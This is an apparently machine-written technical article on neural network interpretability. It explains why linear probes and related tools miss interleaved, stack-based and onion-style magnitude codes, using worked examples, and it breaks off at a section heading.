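# Onion, Magnitude-Coded and Interleaved Representations That Linear Readout Misses

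## What a linear readout is and what it can miss

Onion, magnitude-coded and interleaved representations are ways for an artificial neural network to store information that the usual tools for inspecting networks tend to miss. These tools come from interpretability, the branch of machine learning research that tries to work out what a trained network computes by studying its internal numbers. Most of them assume that a piece of information lies along a direction in those numbers, so that a weighted sum can pick it out. This assumption has been useful, and researchers have found many such directions in language models. But a failed search for a direction doesn't show whether the information is absent or stored in some other form, so exceptions to the assumption matter even if they are few.

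### Directions, projections and norms

A neural network processes an input layer by layer. At each point it holds a list of numbers, called its activation vector or hidden state. We can treat this list as an arrow from the origin in a space with one dimension per number. Large language models hold thousands of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word), but two are enough to show the geometry.

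The vector h = (3, 4) has length, or norm, √(9 + 16) = 5. Dividing h by its norm gives its direction, (0.6, 0.8). The projection of h onto a direction is how far h extends along it, calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. The projection of h is 3 onto (1, 0), 5 onto its own direction, and 0 onto (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to h. Doubling h to (6, 8) doubles its norm to 10 and doubles every projection, but leaves its direction the same. The arithmetic allows a network to give (3, 4) and (6, 8) unrelated meanings, which would be a magnitude code.

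### Probes, and a case that defeats the linear kind

A linear readout takes a weighted sum of the entries of an activation vector h, w·h + b, and applies at most a threshold or a softmax (a function that turns a list of scores into probabilities). A linear probe is a linear readout that a researcher trains. The researcher runs the network on many inputs, stores the activation vectors from one layer and labels each input with the property of interest, such as whether a sentence is a question. Training adjusts w and b, but not the network, until σ(w·h + b) matches the labels as closely as possible, where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The probe's score is its accuracy on inputs left out of training.

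Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* as a way to follow what each layer contributes. In the networks they examined, the classes became steadily easier to separate linearly with each layer. They attributed this to the last layer, which is a linear classifier and so pushes earlier layers to make the classes linearly separable.

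XOR, the "exactly one of the two" function, shows where a flat boundary fails. Suppose the first entry of a two-number activation vector is 1 when a sentence is a question, and the second is 1 when the sentence is in French. The property to predict is whether exactly one of these holds, which is true at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and false at (0, 0) and (1, 1). A linear probe would need

- w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0 for the two true points,
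- b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 for the two false ones.

Adding the first pair of inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the second pair gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, so no weights satisfy both. The best line gets three of the four points right. An ordinary logistic probe trained on equal numbers of each point does worse, because its weights go to zero and it outputs 0.5 for every point. The two numbers still determine the answer. With ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, ReLU(h₁ + h₂) − 2·ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1) gives the right answer at all four points.

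That formula is a small MLP probe, which has a nonlinear layer between the activation vector and the output. An MLP probe can find what a linear one misses, but a high score from such a flexible probe can reflect the probe's own computation. In the XOR example, the probe computes the XOR from two linear features that the network stores, even if the network never computes it.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a way to check whether a probe's accuracy comes from its own capacity to memorise. A control task keeps the inputs but replaces the labels with arbitrary ones, so in principle a probe can succeed only by memorising. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Linear and bilinear probes were the most selective in their tests, even when they carefully limited the size of the other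 probes. But MLP probes were the most accurate on the harder task of predicting which words in a sentence depend on which, which Hewitt and Liang took as a sign that a bilinear function could not extract some of the syntactic information.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) got a clean result from small networks trained on formal tasks such as parity (whether the count of ones so far is odd or even). Probes read parity with an accuracy of at least 0.9997, while control probes, trained with whole runs of labels swapped between sequences, scored between 0.498 and 0.502, which is chance. The paper also shows a limit of MLP probes, which did slightly better than linear probes in some models (0.969 against 0.961 in the second layer of one transformer) and worse in others (0.525 against 0.560). An MLP probe can represent any function a linear probe can, but training does not always find that function.

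In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on a control task fell sharply when a network with random weights replaced the pretrained one. If the probe alone were learning the task, the swap should have made no difference. Control-task accuracy therefore depends partly on how well the representation supports memorising, and low selectivity does not settle whether a probe's accuracy comes from the probe or the network.

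### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

An activation space can hold more feature directions than it has dimensions. For example, three feature directions can lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the projections onto the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so a threshold at zero gives the right answer. When two features are active at strength 1, both are still detected, but at half strength. When all three are, the vectors sum to zero and none can be recovered. In superposition, the activation vector is a sum h = b + x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, with more directions Wᵢ than dimensions. This works as long as few of the strengths xᵢ are nonzero at once. In high-dimensional spaces, the overlaps between directions can be far smaller than in the plane. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*,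 Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate two conditions that people often conflate, that features add up linearly and that a linear readout can recover them. They prove that even when both hold, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, though a nonlinear decoder needs fewer neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to undo superposition without labels. From an activation vector h, it computes a list of strengths f = ReLU(E·h) and rebuilds h as D·f, where the columns of D are learned directions, usually many more than h has entries. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) gives the training objective as minimising ‖h − D·f‖² + λ‖f‖₀, the reconstruction error plus a penalty for each nonzero strength (in practice, a smooth stand-in for that count). The penalty pushes the SAE to explain each activation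 with a few directions. Researchers then name each direction by looking at the inputs that activate it. Whatever the network stores, the SAE describes it as a few directions with a strength on each.

### Reading versus intervening

A successful probe shows that an outside reader can extract a property from the network, but the network may not use it. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish claims about the formation of a representation from claims about its use, and complain that the literature often treats evidence for the first as evidence for the second.

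Testing whether a network uses the information in an activation vector requires changing the vector and observing the output. The basic test is the interchange intervention. Suppose a network adds two numbers, and the hypothesis is that one entry of its hidden state carries the first number. An experimenter runs the network on a base input, 2 + 5, and a source input, 4 + 1, then copies that entry from the source run into the base run and lets the network finish. If the hypothesis is right, the output should now be 9, the source's 4 plus the base's 5. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of outputs that match the prediction over many such pairs.

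A network's variables rarely line up with single entries, so distributed alignment search (DAS) first learns a rotation R of the whole space. The new activation vector is Rᵀ[(I − Π)R·h_base + Π·R·h_source], where Π keeps a number of coordinates that the researcher chose beforehand. DAS rotates both vectors, takes the coordinates that Π keeps from the source and the rest from the base, and then rotates the result back. Researchers rely largely on tests of this type to argue for a causal abstraction, the claim that a simpler algorithm describes the network. Such tests still search for a subspace (a line, a plane or something larger) that holds the variable and nothing else.

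### What the linear representation hypothesis claims

All of these tools are based on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent features as directions. The term spread after Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic used it in their 2022 paper on superposition. Lee and colleagues count 612 papers that had used it by December 2025, 447 of them from that year.

*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes two versions of the linear representation hypothesis: a weak one, that some of the features networks use are directions, and a strong one, that all of them are. Smith considered the weak version well supported and the strong one "much more speculative", since finding many linear features is little evidence about the features not yet found. In later comments he conceded that the evidence supports something looser than his wording, namely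 that people can often find uncontroversial examples of linear directions. He also said he would now call the strong feature hypothesis wrong outright, meaning the strong version together with the assumption that each direction has one meaning a person can understand.

Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), acknowledged that the 2022 definition of "linear" had confused being one-dimensional with behaving linearly in the mathematical sense, and he kept only the second. On his account, features combine by addition, and a feature's intensity corresponds to scaling, so a longer vector in the same direction means more of the same thing. He considered adding a third condition, that a linear function can recover the intensity up to some noise, but left it open. A feature can therefore be linear and occupy several dimensions. Olah thought interpretability could absorb such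 features with little change, whereas a failure of addition or scaling would send researchers "back to the drawing board", even on how to think about a network's weights. Magnitude codes break the scaling condition because a longer vector in the same direction means something different.

Two papers from 2026 question whether there is a single hypothesis to test. Lee and colleagues point out that nobody can refute the weak version, which covers only "some" features, because a defender can always say that a counterexample isn't one of them. They would replace it with a claim about one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset, that there exist weights W and an offset b such that W·h + b predicts the feature with an average error below a stated tolerance. Their examples show why the dataset, feature and layer need to be specified. GloVe word vectors solved 75% of the analogies on one test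 set and under 30% on a larger one. In the language models GPT-J and OLMo 7B, a linear map connects countries to their capitals but not companies to their chief executives, apparently because the company pairs appear together less often in the training text. The proofs that training favours linear structure apply to the final layer, but the clearest experimental evidence comes from the middle layers.

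Yao, Li and Liu (2026) reach a similar conclusion mathematically in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. They describe a family of claims that treat a feature as different kinds of object: a displacement one can add, a set of probe weights, a term in a superposition sum, or a subspace. Displacements and probe weights are easy to confuse because a computer stores both as lists of numbers. Suppose an engineer multiplies the first entry of every activation vector by 10 and has the next layer divide it by 10. The network still computes the same thing, but a displacement of (1, 1) becomes (10, 1), while a probe with weights (1, 1) needs weights (0.1, 1) to give the same readings. The cosine similarity between the two lists falls from 1 to about 0.2.

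Norms look like poor evidence because a change of coordinates can alter them without affecting the network's behaviour, but magnitude codes are somewhat more robust than this implies. If one activation vector is exactly twice another, it stays twice the other however the space is stretched or rotated, and only a shift of the origin changes this.

### Why a circle of weekdays is a different case

The best-known challenge to the hypothesis involves days of the week. Engels and colleagues grouped an SAE's directions by similarity and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the days arranged in order around a circle. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B give evidence that the models use such circles for arithmetic on days and months. No single direction is enough to identify the day, because different days can have the same value along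 any one axis of the circle.

Linear tools can still handle the circle of days. It lies in a plane, and Engels and colleagues call it linear in that sense. If the seven days sit at equal steps of about 51 degrees on a circle of radius 1, projecting onto Monday's direction gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for its two neighbours, and less for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday. Seven weighted sums and a softmax can identify any day. The scaling condition also seems to hold, because the circle's radius varies with the feature's intensity, which makes the whole shape closer to a cone.

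An onion code writes every token of a sequence along the same directions at different scales, as Csordás and colleagues showed for a recurrent network in 2024, and an interleaved code packs two values into the digits of one number. In these codes, no subspace holds only the second token or only the second value. Rotating the space does not separate the items, because they still share directions after any rotation. An interchange intervention that copies the activation along any of those directions from a source input copies part of every item stored there.

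## Two values packed into one number: interleaved codes

A network could in principle store two values in a single number, one in the leading digits and the other in the digits that follow. In an appendix to *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked through a small example of such a code, but they expected trained networks to make little use of anything like it.

### The formula

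Take two numbers x and y between 0 and 1, and a whole number Z. The code is

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. The rounding sorts x into one of Z equal cells, and y sets the position inside the cell. With Z = 10, x = 0.37 and y = 0.62, Zx is 3.7, which rounds down to 3, so t = 3.62/10 = 0.362. Decoding starts by multiplying t by Z, which gives 3.62. The whole part, 3, places x between 0.3 and 0.4, and the remainder, 0.62, is y. The decoder recovers y exactly and loses everything after the first digit of x.

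The interleaved code has a lower error than linear compression. If x and y are independent and uniform, a linear scheme that compresses both into one number leaves a total squared error of at least 1/12, or about 0.083, whether it keeps x and drops y or stores their average. The interleaved code's only error comes from rounding x, and it is 1/(12Z²) if the decoder outputs the midpoint of the cell. At Z = 3 this is about 0.009, one-ninth of the linear minimum.

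Rounding down is discontinuous, though, and a ReLU network can compute only continuous functions. Elhage and colleagues therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp. Even with ramps 0.1 wide and Z as small as 3, the code had a lower error than the linear schemes.

### What a linear probe recovers

Write k for ⌊Zx⌋, the cell number. For uniform inputs, k takes each value from 0 to Z − 1 equally often and is independent of y, so

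- Var(k) = (Z² − 1)/12 and Var(y) = 1/12,
- Var(t) = [Var(k) + Var(y)]/Z² = 1/12.

The best linear prediction of a variable from t explains a share of its variance, R², equal to its squared correlation with t. Because k and y are independent, R² is also the share of Var(t) that the variable contributes:

- R²(k) = 1 − 1/Z²
- R²(y) = 1/Z²

At Z = 10, a linear probe explains 99% of the variance of the rounded x and 1% of the variance of y, although t determines y exactly. The best linear guess for y is 0.5 + (t − 0.5)/10, which is always between 0.45 and 0.55. In the worked example it gives 0.486 when the true value is 0.62. The best threshold on t for deciding whether y is above 0.5 is right only 55% of the time. A researcher with these numbers would probably conclude that t is a slightly noisy copy of x. An MLP probe could recover y, but only with enough neurons to fit a sawtooth with ten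 teeth.

The encoding is linear, because t is k/Z plus y/Z, two features added along one direction. Elhage and colleagues similarly said that nonlinear codes can count as linear ones "with more exotic features". But y cannot be recovered linearly, a condition that Olah left open in 2024. If the definition doesn't require linear recovery, the linear representation hypothesis can be true of a network whose contents a linear probe cannot read.

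### The price in noise

An error in t becomes an error Z times as large in y. With Z = 10, noise of 0.01 in t moves y by 0.1. Errors near a cell boundary are worse. If x = 0.37 and y = 0.99, then t = 0.399, and an error of 0.002 turns it into 0.401. The decoder now puts x in the next cell and returns 0.01 for y. Normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 moves t into the wrong cell about 7% of the time.

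Above a certain noise level, the network would do better to store x alone and guess 0.5 for y. For a plain floor-and-remainder decoder, that level is a standard deviation of about 0.013 at Z = 10 and just under 0.05 at Z = 3. This matters in practice because superposed features overlap, which fills a large network's activations with small disturbances. Some of the noise may be removable. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites experiments by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which perturbing large language models gave evidence of error correction for specific features. Nobody seems to have tested whether such correction would protect the trailing digits of a packed number.

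Finite precision limits the code even without noise. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the number of dimensions does not limit how many messages an activation vector can hold if its entries have unlimited precision. If distinguishable values must be at least δ apart, m numbers between −R and R allow at most (1 + 2R/δ)^m combinations. For example, one number between 0 and 1 with δ = 0.01 has 101 distinguishable values, which interleaving at Z = 10 divides into roughly ten levels for x and ten for y.

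*A Synthetic Pseudo-Autoencoder Invites Examination of Tacit Assumptions in Neural Network Design* (2025) shows the same tradeoff in a network with hand-set weights. The network packs several integers into one neuron, which saves neurons but not bits, because that neuron needs as many digits as all the integers together.

### A whole stack in one number

The idea is much older than interpretability research. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, used it to prove that a recurrent network, which feeds its state back into itself at every step, can simulate any Turing machine using a fixed number of neurons. A Turing machine is the standard abstract model of a computer, with an unlimited tape and a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time. The symbols to the left and right of the head can be treated as two stacks, which are lists that change only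 at the top. Moving the head takes a symbol off one stack and puts it on the other.

Each stack of zeros and ones becomes a single fraction q in base 4. The digit 1 stands for a stored 0, the digit 3 stands for a stored 1, and the top of the stack comes first. A 1 on top of a 0 is 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. The stack operations are then short formulas, where clip sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1:

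- pushing a symbol a: (q + 2a + 1)/4
- reading the top: clip(4q − 2)
- popping a top symbol a: 4q − 2a − 1
- testing for emptiness: clip(4q), which is 0 only for an empty stack

Pushing a 0 onto 0.8125 gives 0.453125. Reading the top gives clip(−0.1875) = 0, which is correct. Popping the 0 gives 4 × 0.453125 − 1 = 0.8125 again.

In base 4, stacks with a 0 on top fall between 1/4 and 1/2, and stacks with a 1 on top fall between 3/4 and 1, so there is a gap that lets one clipped neuron tell them apart. In base 2, a 0 followed by many 1s is almost the same number as a 1 followed by 0s, and Siegelmann and Sontag noted that a binary code would not allow such simple operations. Their universal machine needs at most 1,058 neurons, few of which are for the stacks. In the version in *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023), each stack takes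 three neurons, for its contents, its top symbol and the emptiness test.

A linear probe on q recovers the top symbol well but the lower ones poorly. For a long stack of random symbols, the same variance argument gives R² of about 94% for the top symbol, 6% for the second and 0.4% for the third. Decoding multiplies noise as it does with two values, but here each pop multiplies the error by 4 again. An error of 0.001 grows to 0.256 after four pops, which is wider than the gap that separates a 0 from a 1.

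Each symbol also takes two binary places, so a 32-bit floating-point number holds about 12 symbols and a 16-bit one about 5. This supports the warning in *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) that packing a tape into single neurons soon runs into hardware limits. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) provides a runnable version whose precision must grow in proportion to the space the simulated machine uses. The library calculates the network's weights from a description of the machine, without training.

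### Reasons to expect such codes to be rare

Elhage and colleagues thought that nonlinear codes are "generally inefficient" for neural networks and gave three reasons.

One drawback is that a network has to unpack the values before it can compute with them, because most of its computation is linear. At Z = 10, for instance, 0.362 holds (3, 0.62) and 0.254 holds (2, 0.54). Their sum, 0.616, decodes as (6, 0.16), but the separate sums are 5 and 1.16, because the y values overflow into the next cell. Packing would therefore help only when a network carries information across many layers without using it, for example in a transformer's residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to.

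The argument holds for general arithmetic, but the stack is a counterexample for tasks that need only the latest item. Pushing and popping are weighted sums, and reading the top takes one neuron, so the network never has to unpack the rest. Elhage and colleagues accepted that such schemes were possible in principle but suspected that models were unlikely to learn one. If a model did, they argued, researchers could reverse engineer the packing and unpacking like any other circuit. This is fair, but researchers first have to notice that there is something to unpack, and a probe that explains 99% of the variance of x gives them little reason to look.

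Another reason is that the code may be hard to find by gradient descent. The floor function is flat between its jumps, so its gradient there is zero and can't be used to learn where the jumps should go. Replacing each jump with a ramp gives a useful gradient only for inputs that land on the ramp. The packing and unpacking layers also have to agree closely. At Z = 10, a 1% mismatch in scale between them moves y by up to 0.1.

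There is little direct evidence for this. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) trained a network to compute more ReLU functions than it had hidden neurons, penalising the fourth power of the error instead of the square. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, the trained network encodes each feature as a pattern over a few neurons and decodes it linearly. So training under pressure to compress produced a linear code, but the network had only one hidden layer, which left no spare layers in which to pack and unpack digits.

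The remaining reason is the number of neurons. Elhage and colleagues allowed two ReLU neurons for each line segment of the ramped functions, which comes to 12Z neurons, or 36 at Z = 3, for packing and unpacking together. A smaller design builds each ramp of width ε starting at a as [ReLU(x − a) − ReLU(x − a − ε)]/ε, which takes two neurons. Z = 3 has two jumps, so packing takes four neurons and unpacking takes four, after which y is Zt minus the recovered cell number. Carrying y and t forward takes one neuron each, for a total of 10.

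Depth can reduce the number of neurons further. *On the expressivity of deep Heaviside networks* (2025) proves that deep networks of step-function neurons can compute the digits of a number in sequence, using s neurons for each digit in base s + 1. Two decimal digits then take 18 neurons, compared with the 99 a single layer would need to tell 100 cells apart. *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity* (2026) designs an activation function that by itself extracts any chosen digit of a packed integer. Standard networks don't use such activation functions, and step functions don't suit ordinary gradient training.

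The number of neurons required is therefore a weaker objection than the figure of 36 suggests, at least for two values that are always present. Superposition, the main alternative, does badly in that case, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledged. When features are rarely active, two can share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions, and reading each one takes a single ReLU neuron. Elhage and colleagues suspected that superposition would prevail in large models, where most features are sparse, but called this "just intuition".

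### Trained networks

No work from 2026 or earlier seems to have shown a trained network using an interleaved code. The recent papers on digit packing use hand-designed weights or activation functions. The lack of a trained example is only weak evidence that none exists, because most searches look for directions and would mistake t for x.

The nearest trained case is in *Learning the Dynamics of Embedded Clauses* (Bodén and Blair, 2003). Bodén and Blair wanted to know whether recurrent networks could learn anything like Siegelmann and Sontag's stack, so they trained networks with two state neurons to predict the next letter in strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. The network has to remember how many a's it has read to predict where the b's stop.

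Around 150 of 1,200 networks learned to handle every string with up to ten a's, and the best training settings succeeded in 40 of 200 runs. About 80% of the successful networks counted by oscillating around a fixed point. In a sample of 60 of these, each a multiplied the distance to one fixed point by about 0.68, and each b multiplied the distance from another by about 1.42. The product of the two factors averaged 0.96, so the b's nearly undo the a's, much as popping undoes pushing. Gradient descent can therefore find a code that stores information at ever finer scales, though it fails in most runs. But the task has only one symbol to push, so the state holds a count and not a sequence of different values.

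## A recurrent network that stores a sequence at different scales

Bodén and Blair's networks could count, but they had only one kind of letter to remember. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Potts and colleagues trained recurrent networks to remember sequences drawn from 30 different symbols. The smallest networks gave each symbol its own direction and stored each token at its own scale, with the first token largest. Scale encodes only the order of the tokens, whereas in an interleaved code it separates the values themselves. Csordás and colleagues called this an onion representation because a decoder has to peel off the outermost token before it can read the next one.

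### The repeat task

In the repeat task, a network reads a sequence of tokens followed by a start marker, then has to output the same tokens in the same order. Each sequence has a random length from 1 to 9, and each token is drawn at random from 30 symbols, so repeats are common. Csordás and colleagues trained networks on a million such sequences and tested them on 5,000 others. There are about 20 trillion possible sequences, so a network cannot pass the test by memorising the training set.

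The onion code depends on the network receiving its own previous output as its next input during recall. After reading (a, b, c, c) and the marker, the network should output a. It then receives that a as input and should output b, and so on.

The network reads one token at a time and keeps only its hidden state, so at the start of recall all its information about the sequence has to fit into a single activation vector. Csordás and colleagues trained networks with hidden states of 48 to 1,024 entries, five networks of each size. Those with 128 or more entries repeated essentially every test sequence without a mistake, while those with 64 did so for 97% of sequences and those with 48 for 95%.

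### The gated recurrent unit

A traditional recurrent network recomputes its whole hidden state at every step, which makes it hard to retain information for long. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) keeps part of the old state and adds new content to it. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) introduced the unit, and Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues compared it with older designs in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (2014). Csordás and colleagues preferred the GRU to the better-known LSTM because it has one state to study instead of two.

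Let x_t be the vector for the token at step t and h_{t−1} the state from the step before. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry, and tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1. The matrices W and U and the offsets b are learned. Each step then computes

- the update gate, z_t = σ(W_z·x_t + U_z·h_{t−1} + b_z)
- the reset gate, r_t = σ(W_r·x_t + U_r·h_{t−1} + b_r)
- the candidate, u_t = tanh(W_h·x_t + U_h·(r_t ⊙ h_{t−1}) + b_h)
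- the new state, h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ u_t

In the first three lines, Csordás and colleagues print h_t where this report has h_{t−1}. That must be a slip, because h_t is not computed until the fourth line. The 2014 paper on phrase representations describes the update gate the opposite way, with an active gate keeping the old state.

Each entry of the state has its own update gate, z. At z = 1 the candidate replaces the old value, at z = 0 the old value stays, and at z = 0.1 the new value is 90% old and 10% candidate. Chung and colleagues note that one gate controls both how much the GRU keeps and how much it adds. A GRU that writes a token at a small scale therefore has to keep most of its old state.

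A closed reset gate (r = 0) makes the candidate depend on the current token alone. Applying the fourth line L times from a state of zero then gives

h_L = w_1 ⊙ u_1 + … + w_L ⊙ u_L, where w_j = z_j ⊙ (1 − z_{j+1}) ⊙ … ⊙ (1 − z_L).

The weight of token j is the gate at step j, multiplied by the fraction of the state that each later step keeps. If the gate is 0.6 at every step, four tokens end up with weights of 0.038, 0.096, 0.24 and 0.6, so the newest token has the largest weight. For the first token to have the largest weight, the gates have to close as the sequence goes on.

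### Two ways for the gates to close

Csordás and colleagues found the onion code by looking at these gates. In a network with 64 entries, all the gates closed gradually and together. The values in this table are an illustration, chosen so that each weight is 0.4 times the one before:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update gate, same for every entry | 1 | 0.286 | 0.103 | 0.039 |
| Weight of this step's token in the final state | 0.616 | 0.246 | 0.099 | 0.039 |

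All four tokens occupy the same entries of the state and differ only in size.

In a network with 1,024 entries, the gates closed sharply, and different groups closed at different steps. Simplified to four tokens and four groups, the pattern looks like this:

| Entries | Gate at step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Token held at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | first |
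| Group 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | second |
| Group 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | third |
| Group 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | fourth |

Group 2 takes in the first token, overwrites it with the second and then freezes. The token at each position ends up stored in its own dimensions. A weighted sum over group 3 therefore identifies the third token, and an experimenter can replace that token by copying group 3 from another run. The linear representation hypothesis fits this network well. The gating pattern was the same for every input, so the gates in the large network depend on position in the sequence, not on the tokens.

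### The toy model, step by step

Csordás and colleagues also built a toy model that has no gates and stores tokens by scale alone. It has a memory vector h, initially zero, and a number s, the current scale, initially 1. To store a token, the model adds s·E(token) to h, where E(token) is the vector for that token, and then multiplies s by a factor γ, set to 0.4. When recall begins, the model resets s to −1 and again multiplies it by γ at each step, so the same update now subtracts a token from h. Training adjusts only the token vectors and the output layer.

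Storing (a, b, c, c) uses the scales 1, 0.4, 0.16 and 0.064:

h = E(a) + 0.4E(b) + 0.16E(c) + 0.064E(c) = E(a) + 0.4E(b) + 0.224E(c)

Suppose for simplicity that the token vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so that projecting h onto a token's vector gives that token's coefficient. The output layer picks the largest. (The formula for s puts the jump to −1 one step after the last stored token, so this example leaves out the start marker and feeds the first recalled token back at that step.)

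| Recall step | Coefficient of a | of b | of c | Output | Amount removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.224 | a | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.224 | b | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.224 | c | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.064 | c | 0.064 |

At the third step, the model removes only the scheduled 0.16 and leaves 0.064 for the second c. After the fourth step, the memory is empty. All five training runs of the toy model reached perfect validation accuracy.

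Choosing the largest token is the nonlinear step in this procedure. The output layer turns a mixture of tokens into one token, and the feedback returns that token at full strength for the model to scale and subtract. A wrong first choice therefore makes the later ones wrong too. If the model outputs b first, it removes E(b) and leaves E(a) untouched. It then outputs a three times, because it removes a at the scales meant for later tokens. The result is (b, a, a, a), with every position wrong.

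Recall also depends on the overall size of the state. Doubling h leaves the order of the coefficients unchanged, so the first output is still a. But the model then subtracts only 1 from a coefficient of 2, so the second output is a again. *Order by Scale* reports that a small attention-only transformer encodes order in the relative sizes of the vectors in a weighted sum, and contrasts this with the onion code, which it calls an "absolute magnitude-based" mechanism. But the onion decoder uses both relative and absolute size. It compares the tokens with each other to choose one, then removes it using a fixed schedule of scales.

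A GRU can remove a from its state even though its update gate shrinks the old state whenever it adds something. The gradual gates above give weights of 0.616 to a, 0.246 to b and 0.138 to the two c's together. If the candidate is −E(a) and every gate is at 0.381, the coefficient of a becomes 0.619 × 0.616 − 0.381 ≈ 0. The other coefficients all shrink by the same factor of 0.619, so their proportions stay the same and b's is now the largest. A trained network may use a different setting.

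### Why the factor must be under one half

A token is safe from the ones behind it if their combined size is smaller than its own. Different tokens behind it compete separately, so the worst case is when they are all the same symbol and add up along one direction. For a first token at scale 1, the later tokens then contribute

γ + γ² + γ³ + … + γ^(L−1) < γ/(1 − γ),

and γ/(1 − γ) is below 1 exactly when γ is below 1/2. At γ = 0.4 the later tokens can never add up to more than 0.667, so the first token always leads by at least a third. The same holds for every later token, because once the model has removed the first, the remaining sum has the same form at 0.4 times the size.

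With γ = 0.6, the sequence (a, b, b, b) gives b a coefficient of 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 = 1.176. This is larger than a's coefficient of 1, so the model outputs b first. Without repeated symbols, any factor below 1 would keep the coefficients in the right order. For example, (a, b, c) at γ = 0.9 would give 1, 0.9 and 0.81. When symbols can repeat, the exact limit on γ for sequences of at most nine tokens is about 0.501, but at that limit the first symbol's lead can be close to zero.

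A smaller factor makes each token larger relative to those after it, but it also makes the last tokens tiny. With a factor of 0.4, the ninth token has a scale of 0.4⁸, or about 0.00066, compared with 0.00000001 for a factor of 0.1. A factor of 0.4 keeps a reasonable difference in scale between tokens without shrinking the last ones more than necessary.

### What this does to the strong linear hypothesis

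To repeat a sequence, a network has to represent facts such as "the third token is c", and the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis requires a separate direction for each of these facts. The onion code has no direction specific to the third position. It uses E(c) for c in both the third and fourth positions, and when c fills both, the two contributions combine into a single coefficient of 0.224.

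Other ways of storing order in a vector do not have this problem. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) considers how to represent an ordered pair (x, y) as one vector. The plain sum x + y loses the order, because (y, x) gives the same result. The sum A·x + B·y, with two different matrices A and B, keeps it. If A and B are random rotations, A·v and B·v are nearly perpendicular for each token vector v, so projecting onto A·v shows whether the token came first, and projecting onto B·v shows whether it came second. The onion code is the special case in which A leaves every vector unchanged and B multiplies it by 0.4. It still keeps the order, because x + 0.4y is not the same as y + 0.4x, but A·v and B·v now point the same way, so projecting onto either gives the same information.

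Two symbols and two positions are enough to show that a linear readout cannot recover the second token. Suppose the readout scores a and b as candidates for the second token, and let D be the score of a minus the score of b. Both scores are weighted sums of the state plus an offset, so D equals p times the coefficient of a, plus q times the coefficient of b, plus a constant r. The readout has to satisfy

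- p + 0.4q + r < 0 for the sequence ab, and 0.4p + q + r > 0 for ba, which together require q > p
- 1.4p + r > 0 for aa, and 1.4q + r < 0 for bb, which together require p > q

so no weights work for all four sequences. The reason is easy to see on a line. The coefficient of a minus the coefficient of b is −1.4 for bb, −0.6 for ba, 0.6 for ab and 1.4 for aa. Going along the line, the first token changes from b to a once, at zero, and a single threshold finds it. The second token goes b, a, b, a. The best threshold gets three of the four right, as in the XOR example, and changing γ to any other value between 0 and 1 does not help.

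The onion code meets the first of Olah's two conditions for a linear representation, that features combine by addition, because the state is a sum of token vectors, each with a strength. It fails the second, that a longer vector consistently means more of the same thing. When no symbol repeats, a larger coefficient of c means that c is due sooner. When symbols repeat, a longer vector along E(c) can mean either an earlier c or an additional one. For example, a coefficient of 0.224 lies between the values for second place (0.4) and third place (0.16), but it means that c fills the third and fourth places.

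Csordás and colleagues' claim that it is "impossible to isolate the position associated with a given scale" is correct for linear subspaces, but the state still contains that information. When the scaling factor is below one half, each coefficient is a sum of distinct powers of that factor in only one way. With a factor of 0.4, for example, 0.224 can only be 0.16 + 0.064. A nonlinear function could therefore list the positions of c directly, without removing a and b first. It would need a sharp step for every combination of positions, and the MLP probe that Csordás and colleagues trained on their small networks failed to do this.

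### The comparison with place value

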